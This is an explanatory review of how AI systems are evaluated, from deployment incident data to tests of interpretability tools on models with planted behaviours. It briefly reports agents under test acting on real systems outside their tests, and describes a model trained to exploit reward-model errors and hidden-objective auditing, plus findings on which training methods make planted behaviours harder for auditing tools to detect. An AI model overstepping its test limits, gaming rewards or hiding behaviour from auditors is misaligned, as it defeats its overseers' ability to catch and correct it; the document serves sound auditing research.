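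Before staff showed signs of planning treatment, the early model did no better than guessing. An earlier cut-off also changes which patients and predictions remain in the sample, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is not an exact measure of how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions. But a hospital that wanted an early warning needed the second figure, which neither Epic's original result nor the 2021 check included.

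Excluding predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture hardly changed the updated model's result. The two versions use different cut-offs, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but dismissing the new version because the old one failed would probably have been a mistake. Yang and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own check at the stage of care where doctors will use it.

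Observing a model in use can also understate its accuracy when people act on its predictions. If a model correctly warns of sepsis and early treatment prevents it, the records will show a false alarm. An analyst can't tell these useful warnings from real mistakes without a comparison group of patients for whom staff received no warning.

### Failures per use

Many records of systems in use contain only failures. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people often treat data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if it were meant for comparing systems. Their main example is self-driving cars. US rules require companies to report certain crashes, but the federal crash database does not adjust for how far each company's cars have driven.

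Suppose one company's cars crash 40 times in 20 million miles and another's crash 10 times in 2 million. Their rates are 2 and 5 crashes per million miles, so the first company has the safer record despite having more crashes. Similarly, 50 complaints about a chatbot service with 100 million conversations are better evidence of reliability than 20 complaints about one with a million.

Exposure, or the number of uses, needs a suitable unit. For an AI agent, the unit could be the task, the hour or the single action, and the choice can make the same agent look safe or unsafe. If an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 actions and a typical task takes 200 actions, about 2% of tasks include a harmful action. A customer who delegates whole tasks needs to know this rate per task.

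Even a correct rate applies only to the conditions in which people used the system. California used to require companies to report how often self-driving cars under test disengaged, handing control back to a person. A company could lower its rate by choosing easier roads, and the reports left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not comparisons between companies.

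Reporting also varies. A company whose cars transmit detailed data will learn of minor crashes that another company never hears about, and so will seem less safe. Several reports can describe the same crash, and early ones may be incomplete or unverified. Similarly, a developer that builds a better monitor for its AI agents may record more misbehaviour even though the agents have not changed.

Better data can solve some of these problems. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Kusano and co-authors that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with human benchmarks. Its conclusions depend on how well the benchmarks match the places and roads where the cars drove, and they are stronger for common crashes than for rare ones. By the rule of three, showing that fatal crashes occur less than once in 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

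Waymo could supply the mileage because it runs the cars. Lin and colleagues see a general conflict of interest, since the organisation with the best data usually has the strongest interest in the result. The same conflict arose when OpenAI checked its forecasts against its own production traffic. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator states in advance the claim, the outcome, the measure of exposure, the conditions of use and the comparison group, and discloses who controls the data. They also want developers to plan the evaluation before release, because nobody can later count uses that the system did not log. They support the proposal with argument and examples but do not test whether such contracts improve decisions.

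### Reports of single incidents

In summer 2026, AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents under test had acted on real systems outside the tests. These disclosures are case reports, like a doctor's account of one patient's unexpected reaction to a drug. One confirmed case refutes a claim that an agent would never do this, or that a particular barrier would always stop it, even if many earlier tests found nothing.

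Case reports do not show how often the behaviour occurs. Three incidents in 1,000 test runs would be a rate of 0.3%, but three in 10 million would be 10,000 times lower. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because some may have gone unnoticed. A developer that finds one will search its records for others, so a cluster of disclosures may partly reflect closer searching.

Knowing the number of runs would let readers calculate the incident rate in the tests, but not in deployment, where the mix of tasks is different and agents may have safeguards that the testers removed. Deployment also involves far more runs and often less supervision, so even a lower rate could produce more incidents in total.

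How to interpret an incident also depends on what the agent treated as real. An agent that mistook an outside system for part of the exercise might leave the same system alone in deployment. The incident would then mainly be evidence that the test was badly isolated, though the harm to the system's owner would be just as real. If the agent had clear information that the system belonged to someone else and acted anyway, the incident is stronger evidence of how it would behave in deployment. The agent's written reasoning can help distinguish these cases, but it may not reflect what produced the action.

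Investigators can turn a case report into a measurement by recreating the situation in a properly isolated environment and running it many times. If the agent repeats the action in 12 of 400 runs, the rate in that situation is about 3%. To forecast the number of incidents in deployment, they would also need to know how often real tasks put an agent in that situation.

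## Explanation tools: checks that need no known answer

Researchers can eventually check a forecast about deployment against an outcome, such as a crash count or a trial result, but they usually can't check an explanation of a model's answer this way, because nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary model. They can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether a tool finds it. To judge tools on models without planted behaviours, they change the model, its input or its internal activity and check whether the explanation fits what happens.

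### A score for each input

Feature attribution scores each part of an input for its influence on the output, and the scores are often shown as a heat map. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 90% probability of being positive, and the probability falls to 70% without the word "amazingly". Word omission, the simplest method, gives that word a score of 0.2. LIME runs the classifier on many altered versions of the input, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. A saliency map uses gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if the numbers representing a word or pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these rates along a path from a blank reference input to the real one. SHAP adds the parts of the input one at a time and averages each part's effect over all possible orders.

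These methods can give different scores even when each is applied correctly. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the classifier gives it a 95% probability of being positive if at least one of the words is present and 50% if neither is. Word omission measures the effect of removing a single word, which leaves the probability at 95%, so both words score zero. SHAP divides the total effect between the words by averaging over the orders in which they could be added. The first word added raises the probability by 45 percentage points and the second adds nothing, so each word scores 22.5.

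### A dictionary of internal features

Sparse autoencoders explain a model's internal activity instead of its inputs. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. If x is the list of numbers inside the model at one point in a text, the autoencoder approximates it as

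x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where each d is a learned direction, or feature, and each z is how active that feature is. An encoder computes the z values and a decoder holds the directions. The usual training objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|,

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises errors, and the second keeps most z values at zero. Some versions limit the number of active features directly.

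In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on Google's Gemma-2-2B. One layer of that model has 2,304 numbers per token. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

Training does not label the features, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate a feature most and ask for a description. A language model then uses only the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The share it gets right is the AutoInterp score, and guessing gives 0.5. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for a language model with sparsity built into its neurons, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. The paper justifies the measure on the grounds that it agrees closely with human judgements of whether a neuron is interpretable.

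### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

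An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, although every highlight is false. Researchers therefore need to test practical usefulness separately from faithfulness.

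A high AutoInterp score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, not just that it sounds plausible. But it does not show that the model uses the feature, or that the feature reflects anything the model learned in training. The score's agreement with human ratings is not evidence for either claim.

Existing tests of faithfulness also rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three: two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and each part of an input contributes independently. The first is doubtful, because two programs can give the same products when one looks them up in a table and the other uses repeated addition. A tool that correctly gave the two programs different explanations would fail a test based on this assumption. The "superb" and "brilliant"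 example contradicts the third assumption.

### Randomisation

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when somebody destroys that learning. In 2018, Adebayo and co-authors used this idea to design two tests for saliency maps. In one, they replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained classifier.

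Plain gradients changed as they should, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant, gave much the same picture after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Its maps looked right because they outlined the object in the photograph, but an edge detector does that too, without using the model. A method that fails this test can't be explaining what the randomised layers learned, but passing doesn't show that a method is right, since its heat maps could change with the parameters and be inaccurate every time.

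Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies whose parameters were random but had the same mean and variance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each version and labelled 100 features from each. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, which removed the text's meaning. The score then fell almost to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models.

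In an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant compares it to a study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon. Others blame the metric rather than the autoencoders. A random network still gives the word "file" a consistent internal pattern, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active only on "file", and such features are the easiest to label. The discussion also quotes an experiment that Anthropic had already run in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-word features but could not make much sense of the others.

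An average score can hide this difference. For example, 40% of a trained model's features might respond to single words and score 0.95, while the rest respond to more abstract patterns and score 0.85, for an average of 0.89. In a random model, 80% might be single-word features that also score 0.95, while the rest are nonsense and score 0.60, for an average of 0.88.

Heap and colleagues tried to separate the cases by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. They used the entropy

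H = −Σ p_w log₂ p_w,

where p_w is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word w. A feature that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but tended to stay low in the random ones. It was also high in the meaningless control, so entropy can't identify useful features without a second measure. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score is not evidence that they do.

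### Randomising the tool instead of the model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one baseline they fixed every direction in the decoder at a random value and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the decoder and activation thresholds. The table compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a profession. Causal editing measures how well changing features alters one fact without disturbing others. The first row uses a different type of autoencoder from the other two.

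| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most damaging. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, so finding a match is weak evidence that the dictionary is meaningful. Full training made a substantial difference on the other two measures.

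Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders on all the standard measures. For explained variance and causal editing, this conclusion depends on a third baseline, in which each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It reached an explained variance of 0.79, an AutoInterp score of 0.88 against 0.90, and up to 0.78 on causal editing. But a direction at that limit has 36% of its squared length outside the original direction, which leaves considerable room for learning, and the encoder was also free to learn. The result therefore shows that high scores don't require directions far from random ones, but not that an entirely random dictionary would do as well.

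They present their findings as criticism of the metrics, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and suggest using the baselines as a minimum check for new designs. Beating the baselines by a large margin would be better evidence of learning than a high score alone.

### Deletion

If an attribution method ranks some words as important, removing them should change the output. Comprehensiveness measures the drop in the predicted class's probability after their removal:

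C = p(whole text) − p(text without the top-ranked words).

Sufficiency measures the drop when only those words remain:

S = p(whole text) − p(top-ranked words alone).

A faithful ranking should have a high C and a low S. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence is 40% without the top-ranked 10% of words and 85% with only those words. Then C is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and S is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Researchers usually average each score over several percentages, because the result for one cut-off may be due to chance.

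Deleting words or covering parts of an image creates unnatural inputs. "The film was and the acting" is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and so is a photograph with grey squares over it. The classifier's confidence may fall because an important word is missing or because the text no longer makes sense. Removing the same number of random words gives a useful comparison, but it doesn't fully separate the two causes because different deletions can damage a text in different ways.

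In 2019 Hooker and co-authors proposed retraining as a remedy. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new classifier on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new classifier had learned from images with missing pixels, any fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Retraining also showed that much of the information in images is redundant. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, a new classifier still identified more than 60% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

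However, while retraining avoids the unfamiliar inputs that deletion alone creates, it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the original classifier uses only "superb". A faithful method ranks "superb" first. After that word is removed, the new classifier learns to use "brilliant" and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation appears wrong. The pattern of deletions can also reveal the correct label. If a method always removes a bird-shaped area from pictures of birds, the new classifier can learn to recognise the hole.

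### Intervention

An explanation often implies what would happen if something were different. Testers can make that change and run the model to check whether the explanation was right. Unlike deletion, an edit can produce a normal input, such as the same loan application with a higher income.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built this check into a system in which a language model explains another AI model's decisions. They trained three agents to play Crafter, a survival game, with different goals: finding diamonds, hoarding items or not attacking monsters. In a draft explanation, the language model might write that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron. The system then removes the iron from the game state and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system drops or rewrites the claim.

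To score an explanation, a separate evaluation step has a language model read it and predict what the agent will do in five edited game states, then runs the agent in each. Across 41 scenarios, the checked explanations led to correct predictions 46% of the time, compared with 17% without the checking step. Explanations that the language model reflected on, but did not test, led to correct predictions 18% of the time. All three versions scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so readers could not have identified the more faithful explanations by how well they were written.

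The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the system checks its claims with the same kind of edit that the evaluation uses. The predictions also differ between explanations, and simple claims may be easier to confirm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with one that makes as many extra queries without targeting particular claims.

Kim and colleagues' results on older benchmarks show why intervention tests need a baseline too. The task was to predict whether a change in, say, a patient's data would raise or lower a classifier's output, so guessing would score 0.5. A language model without explanation tools scored 0.74, slightly above the new system's 0.70. It could rely on general knowledge, for example that high glucose is a sign of diabetes. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important input. On predictions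 of reoffending, the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54, almost to chance, while the new system's average over all the data sets hardly changed. An explanation can therefore predict a model's behaviour well just because the model behaves as anyone would expect.

Researchers also edit internal features. Korznikov and colleagues used a causal editing test that replaces some of the features active on "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. A successful edit shows that the features can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses them to produce it. The test trains a mask to choose which features to swap. With so many features available, the mask can often find a useful combination even when the individual directions are random, which may explain why the random dictionaries did fairly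 well.

### Testing the metrics

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example of metrics disagreeing. It ranks four explanations of why a classifier labelled "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" positive. LIME's explanation came first when ranked by how many words had to be removed to change the label, and last when ranked by sufficiency.

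To decide which metrics to trust, they define diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

D = P(metric ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v).

Chan and colleagues measure this without knowing which explanation is more faithful. They pair each explanation from a standard attribution method with a set of random scores, and assume that the random one is almost always less faithful. They prove that if this assumption is wrong with probability less than ε, the error in D is below ε. The table shows averages over three collections of film reviews and news for two kinds of text classifier, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

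| Metric | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation between importance and probability as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation between importance and the effect of removal | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words to remove before the verdict changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the verdict | 8.1% | 10.5% |

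The last metric does badly because removing one word rarely changes the verdict. Both explanations then get the same score, which counts as a failure. Even comprehensiveness rates the random explanation at least as highly as the real one in almost a quarter of the pairs. It is therefore unreliable for judging a single explanation, though an average over many could still be informative.

High diagnosticity is also a fairly weak recommendation for a metric, because a metric that distinguishes an attribution method from noise may not distinguish a good method from a mediocre one. The test is also somewhat circular, since word omission scores words by the effect of deleting them and comprehensiveness measures the same effect.

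For sparse autoencoders, researchers can test metrics on artificial data built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly learned the common features, which are enough to reproduce most of the data. High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

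Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used similar data to audit SAEBench, the standard set of metrics. He trained 35 autoencoders, added a perfect one made from the true features, and checked whether better autoencoders got higher scores. Probing accuracy mostly passed, with a correlation with true quality of about 0.5 to 0.9. But at one common setting, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though some were much worse than others.

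Two metrics based on intervention failed. The first trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then removes the features most associated with the irrelevant concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. It ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features instead of the usual 10, the correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. The second metric removes the features that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether recognition of related categories survives. At the usual setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03. In tests on a real language model that removed 500 features, both metrics' scores fell as training continued. Chanin recommends against using either.

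The artificial test could not include AutoInterp, because its labels need real text and the invented features have no meaning to describe. Its scores are at least stable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five repetitions on one Gemma dictionary. Chanin calculates that two single scores must differ by about 0.016 to be reliably different. The gap of 0.02 that Korznikov and colleagues found between trained and partly random dictionaries is barely larger, although they used different dictionaries and settings. When Chanin compared four similar designs, each trained three times, only seven of 34 measures showed clear differences between the designs. On several others, a different design scored best in each of the three training runs.

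### What the impossibility theorems prove

Jacovi and Goldberg argue informally that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must be wrong for some inputs, because simplifying loses information. In 2024 Bilodeau and co-authors proved a more specific result about feature attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two simpler models, each of its scores is the sum of the corresponding scores for those two models.

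Suppose a credit model uses only income, and gives an applicant who earns $60,000 a score of 70 and the reference applicant, who earns $30,000, a score of 50. Any complete method must give income an attribution of +20, whether the model's score rises steadily with income or peaks at $45,000 and then falls. The applicant therefore can't learn from the attribution whether earning a little more would raise the score.

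The theorem extends this to many inputs. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions like the applicant's. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are misleading for most real models. Someone who knows that the credit model's output always rises with income can answer the question from the score. The theorem also doesn't cover methods without these properties, such as plain gradients, which directly measure the effect of a tiny change. Bilodeau and co-authors recommend deciding on the exact question and then querying the model repeatedly. For the applicant's question, one query at $61,000 would be enough.

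### More than one explanation can pass

Two results from 2025 concern mechanistic explanations, which describe the steps a network carries out internally. Méloux and co-authors trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. One way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. Another is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network whose activity matches its steps. With both methods, many incompatible explanations passed the usual tests. This shows that passing these tests does not guarantee a unique explanation, though the experiment covered only tiny networks and does not prove that large ones have the same problem. Stricter tests might also rule out some of the candidates.

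To claim that a network implements an algorithm, researchers map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, then run an intervention test, which checks that changing one has the matching effect on the other. Sutter and co-authors proved that, under some technical assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. This is mainly because a sufficiently complex map can do the computation itself, provided that the network's activity still distinguishes between different inputs. In an experiment with language models that had random parameters and could not do the task, such maps passed the intervention test 100% of the time. The proof does not apply to the simple linear maps that most researchers use, but those maps depend on the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions.

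Sparse autoencoders also vary between training runs. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features reappear when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from a different random start. Agreement between runs must also be compared with a random baseline, since two large dictionaries will contain some similar directions by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* made this comparison and found that, in runs with little computing power, the similarity between trained dictionaries was within 1.5% of the chance level, even though the reconstruction error seemed to have stopped improving.

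Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only needs to predict when a model will refuse a request can use either of two dictionaries if both contain a feature that reliably predicts refusals, as they may. But someone who claims to have found the concepts the model really uses needs a reason to choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring faithfulness by degree, for a particular task or range of inputs, because a method could explain film-review classifiers well and still fail on a model that answers questions.

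## Explanation tools: tests on models with a planted behaviour

Planting a rule or behaviour in a model gives researchers a known answer for scoring explanation tools, but they know less about more realistic models. Researchers who write a formula know what every term contributes, while those who train a chatbot to hide a goal know the goal but not how the network represents it.

### Known formulas

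One approach is to generate data from an equation. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) did this in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*. One of their datasets contained 54 invented loan applications. An equation turned each applicant's job history, credit score and debts into a number, and the applicant got the loan if that number was at least 32. The researchers trained two neural networks on the applications, used LIME to explain the networks' decisions, and compared LIME's scores with scores derived from the equation.

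But the equation describes the data, and the networks may not have learned it. Both classified all 54 applications correctly, but they had trained on those applications and could have memorised them. If LIME's explanation doesn't match the equation, the explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a network that works differently.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, removed this ambiguity by using the formula itself as the model. Each of their models is a sum of terms, such as

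F(x) = x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁,

so the contribution of each term is known exactly. Methods like LIME score each input separately, so when a term depends on two inputs, the researchers add the two scores before comparing. If the term contributes 10 and the scores are 4 and 7, the error is 1. This is lenient, because scores of 30 and −19 would have the same error.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested five methods on 2,000 of these models. SHAP was the most accurate, but every method got worse as the models had more inputs and more interactions between them. LIME's average error seemed to fall as the number of inputs rose only because LIME had failed to produce explanations for many of the more complicated models. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on these formulas should not be expected to work on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions. Success on the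 formulas is much weaker evidence about how a method will do on neural networks, because the networks are harder to explain.

### Known circuits

Researchers can use formulas to test explanations of how inputs affect an output, but to test explanations of what happens inside a network, they need a network whose internal steps they know. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind released in 2023, translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the parameters of a transformer. Its users know which part of the network carries out each step, so they can check whether a method for finding circuits identifies the right parts.

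Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own place in the network's internal activity, whereas trained networks seem to pack many concepts into the same neurons. A method might work on compiled networks only because they are tidy. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, uses small trained transformers instead. The training encourages a chosen part of each network to carry out each step of a known algorithm, and penalises the network if other parts affect the answer. Their parameters look more like those of an ordinary network, but most of the algorithms are very simple.

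For Pando (2026), Zhong and co-authors planted known rules in real language models but left training to determine how each network carries out its rule. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of these models. Each is a version of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, fine-tuned to answer yes or no to a description of a car. The answer depends on a hidden decision tree with one to four levels. One tree gives a yes for any car from 2010 or earlier.

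To test a tool, an AI agent looks at ten of the model's answers and the tool's output, then writes down the rule the model seems to follow. A second agent uses that rule to predict 90 more answers. When Wang and his co-authors ran the same tool five times on the 2010 rule, the second agent got every prediction right each time. But the result can depend heavily on chance. On a rule with three levels, accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and the first agent never worked out the whole rule.

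It also depends on how hard the rule is to guess. In some three-level trees, several branches lead to the same answer, so the tree reduces to a single question, such as whether the car is used. An agent can often work out that question from ten answers without any tool. Pando therefore includes a baseline agent that sees only the answers.

### The 2025 auditing game

Hidden goals are closer to what safety researchers worry about. In 2025 Marks and co-authors, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to give answers that reward models rate highly, even where those ratings are mistaken. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites this among the successes that have made explanation tools look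 promising, because teams used sparse autoencoders to find features connected with the objective.

The game shows that people can find a planted objective with such tools, but it is weak evidence of how much the tools contributed. The team that failed could only prompt the model, while the others could also examine its internal activity and training data. Finding a suspicious document in the training data may be easier than finding a suspicious feature in the model's internal activity, and a developer investigating an objective that arose by accident may have no such document. The game also involved only one model, so it can't show how often the same methods would wrongly flag a model with no hidden objective.

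### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a small set of examples about one subject. Minder and co-authors found that this leaves an easily readable trace in the model's internal activity. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary texts, subtracted the original's activity from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences. They then amplified this average and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity as a steering vector. A model fine-tuned on baking might then write about baking even when asked for a story about something else.

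Much of the trace therefore seems to come from training on a single subject. A tool that reads the trace may be detecting recent training on baking, which is easier than detecting a false belief about baking. Ordinary training covers thousands of subjects, so it may leave no comparable trace of a behaviour that develops during training. Minder and co-authors found that adding unrelated examples to the training data weakened the trace, even at one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones.

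### One behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much a tool's success depends on the way researchers plant the behaviour. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about 1 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. One version gives false advice about cakes, such as to bake them at 450°F. Another favours Italian food, and the third brings up submarines whenever the subject is military.

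They used three basic training methods:

- supervised training on answers that show the behaviour
- supervised training on documents that refer to it, such as invented news articles
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour one of each pair

Each method had one version with only the relevant data and another with an equal amount of unrelated data added. The seventh method, "integrated" DPO, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's makers published their training data, so the researchers could repeat the original preference training with less than 2.5% of the data changed or added to include the behaviour. The model learned the behaviour along with everything else this stage teaches.

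A model that mentions submarines in 90% of its answers about the military may be easier to diagnose than one that does so in 20%, regardless of how each was trained. AuditBench, another collection of models with planted behaviours, varies the training method without controlling for the strength of the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training so that all versions of a behaviour were about equally strong. Among the OLMo models, the submarine versions in the main comparison mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of military answers, up from 21% before training. The cake versions gave false advice in 23% to 31% of answers. The training methods needed very different amounts of data to reach similar rates. For submarines, the integrated model trained on about 385,000 pairs, of which roughly 7,000 concerned the military, while ordinary DPO needed 368 pairs.

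The researchers also excluded submarine models trained on documents, because an AI investigator could often guess the behaviour from some of those models' ordinary answers, without any tool.

### How much the tools found

The study compared four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The logit lens converts activity inside a network into probabilities for words by applying the network's final output step to it. The Jacobian lens is a version that corrects for differences between layers in how the network represents information. The fourth tool, from Minder and co-authors, amplifies the difference between two models.

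To test the activation oracle, the researchers recorded each model's activity on 20 prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour, then subtracted the activity of a reference model that lacked the behaviour. The oracle described the difference. An AI investigator that did not know the planted behaviour read these descriptions and guessed what it was, and two judges marked each guess. The table shows the average share of the judges' verdicts that marked a guess correct.

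| Models | Correct |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All distilled models | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The distilled models (the "students") learned the behaviour by imitating the answers of a model that already had it (the "teacher"). Each student started from a different base model from its teacher's, because a student that shares its teacher's base can also pick up traits through hidden signals in the answers. The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, but the oracle identified it less than half as often in the students as in the teachers.

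To check for false alarms, the researchers also had the judge for one behaviour mark guesses about models with a different planted behaviour. At most 6.4% of these guesses were marked correct, so the 41.1% result is far above chance, but the 5.6% result could be mostly noise.

Results for a single behaviour vary even more. This table shows logit lens results for OLMo models that mention submarines. The last two columns give the total probability the lens assigned to words related to the behaviour, averaged over positions in ordinary chat data, after subtracting the reference model's activity.

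| Training | Answers that mention submarines | Lens, second-last layer | Lens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Example answers with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Example answers alone | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

In the last layer, the lens gives relevant words 20 times as much probability in the model trained only on example answers as in the integrated model, although the integrated model mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the order reverses, and the model trained only on example answers has the lowest score of all the models. The study reports the best layer for each model, but an auditor who didn't already know the planted behaviour wouldn't know which layer was best.

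The integrated models were usually among the hardest to diagnose with the oracle and with amplified differences. With the logit lens, the integrated model trained to favour Italian food was an exception. Otherwise, no training method made models consistently easy or hard to diagnose, and the ranking changed between behaviours, between tools, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The submarine behaviour was also harder to find after training on newly generated data, even with the same training method and a similar strength.

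Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are probably not due to chance in training. But the researchers checked this only for the cake behaviour, which the tools rarely found under any method, so the results had little room to vary.

### Harder to find and more realistic

If real hidden behaviours resemble those in the integrated models, earlier tests made the tools look much better than they are. However, the integrated models may be hard to diagnose partly because the researchers, by default, compared each one with an "ancestor", an earlier version without the behaviour. Integrated training began before the ordinary preference stage, so the difference between the two versions may include everything else the model learned in that stage. An auditor of a real model would face the same problem, but it would be a limit of comparing models rather than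 evidence that integrated training hides behaviour more deeply.

The case for realism is weaker for distilled models. Like other fine-tuned models, they learn from a narrow set of prompts. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are harder to diagnose because their training data lacks the unnatural style of invented examples, though they did not test this explanation. They reasonably recommend distilled models as cheap, difficult test cases, but difficulty alone doesn't show that a test resembles real use.

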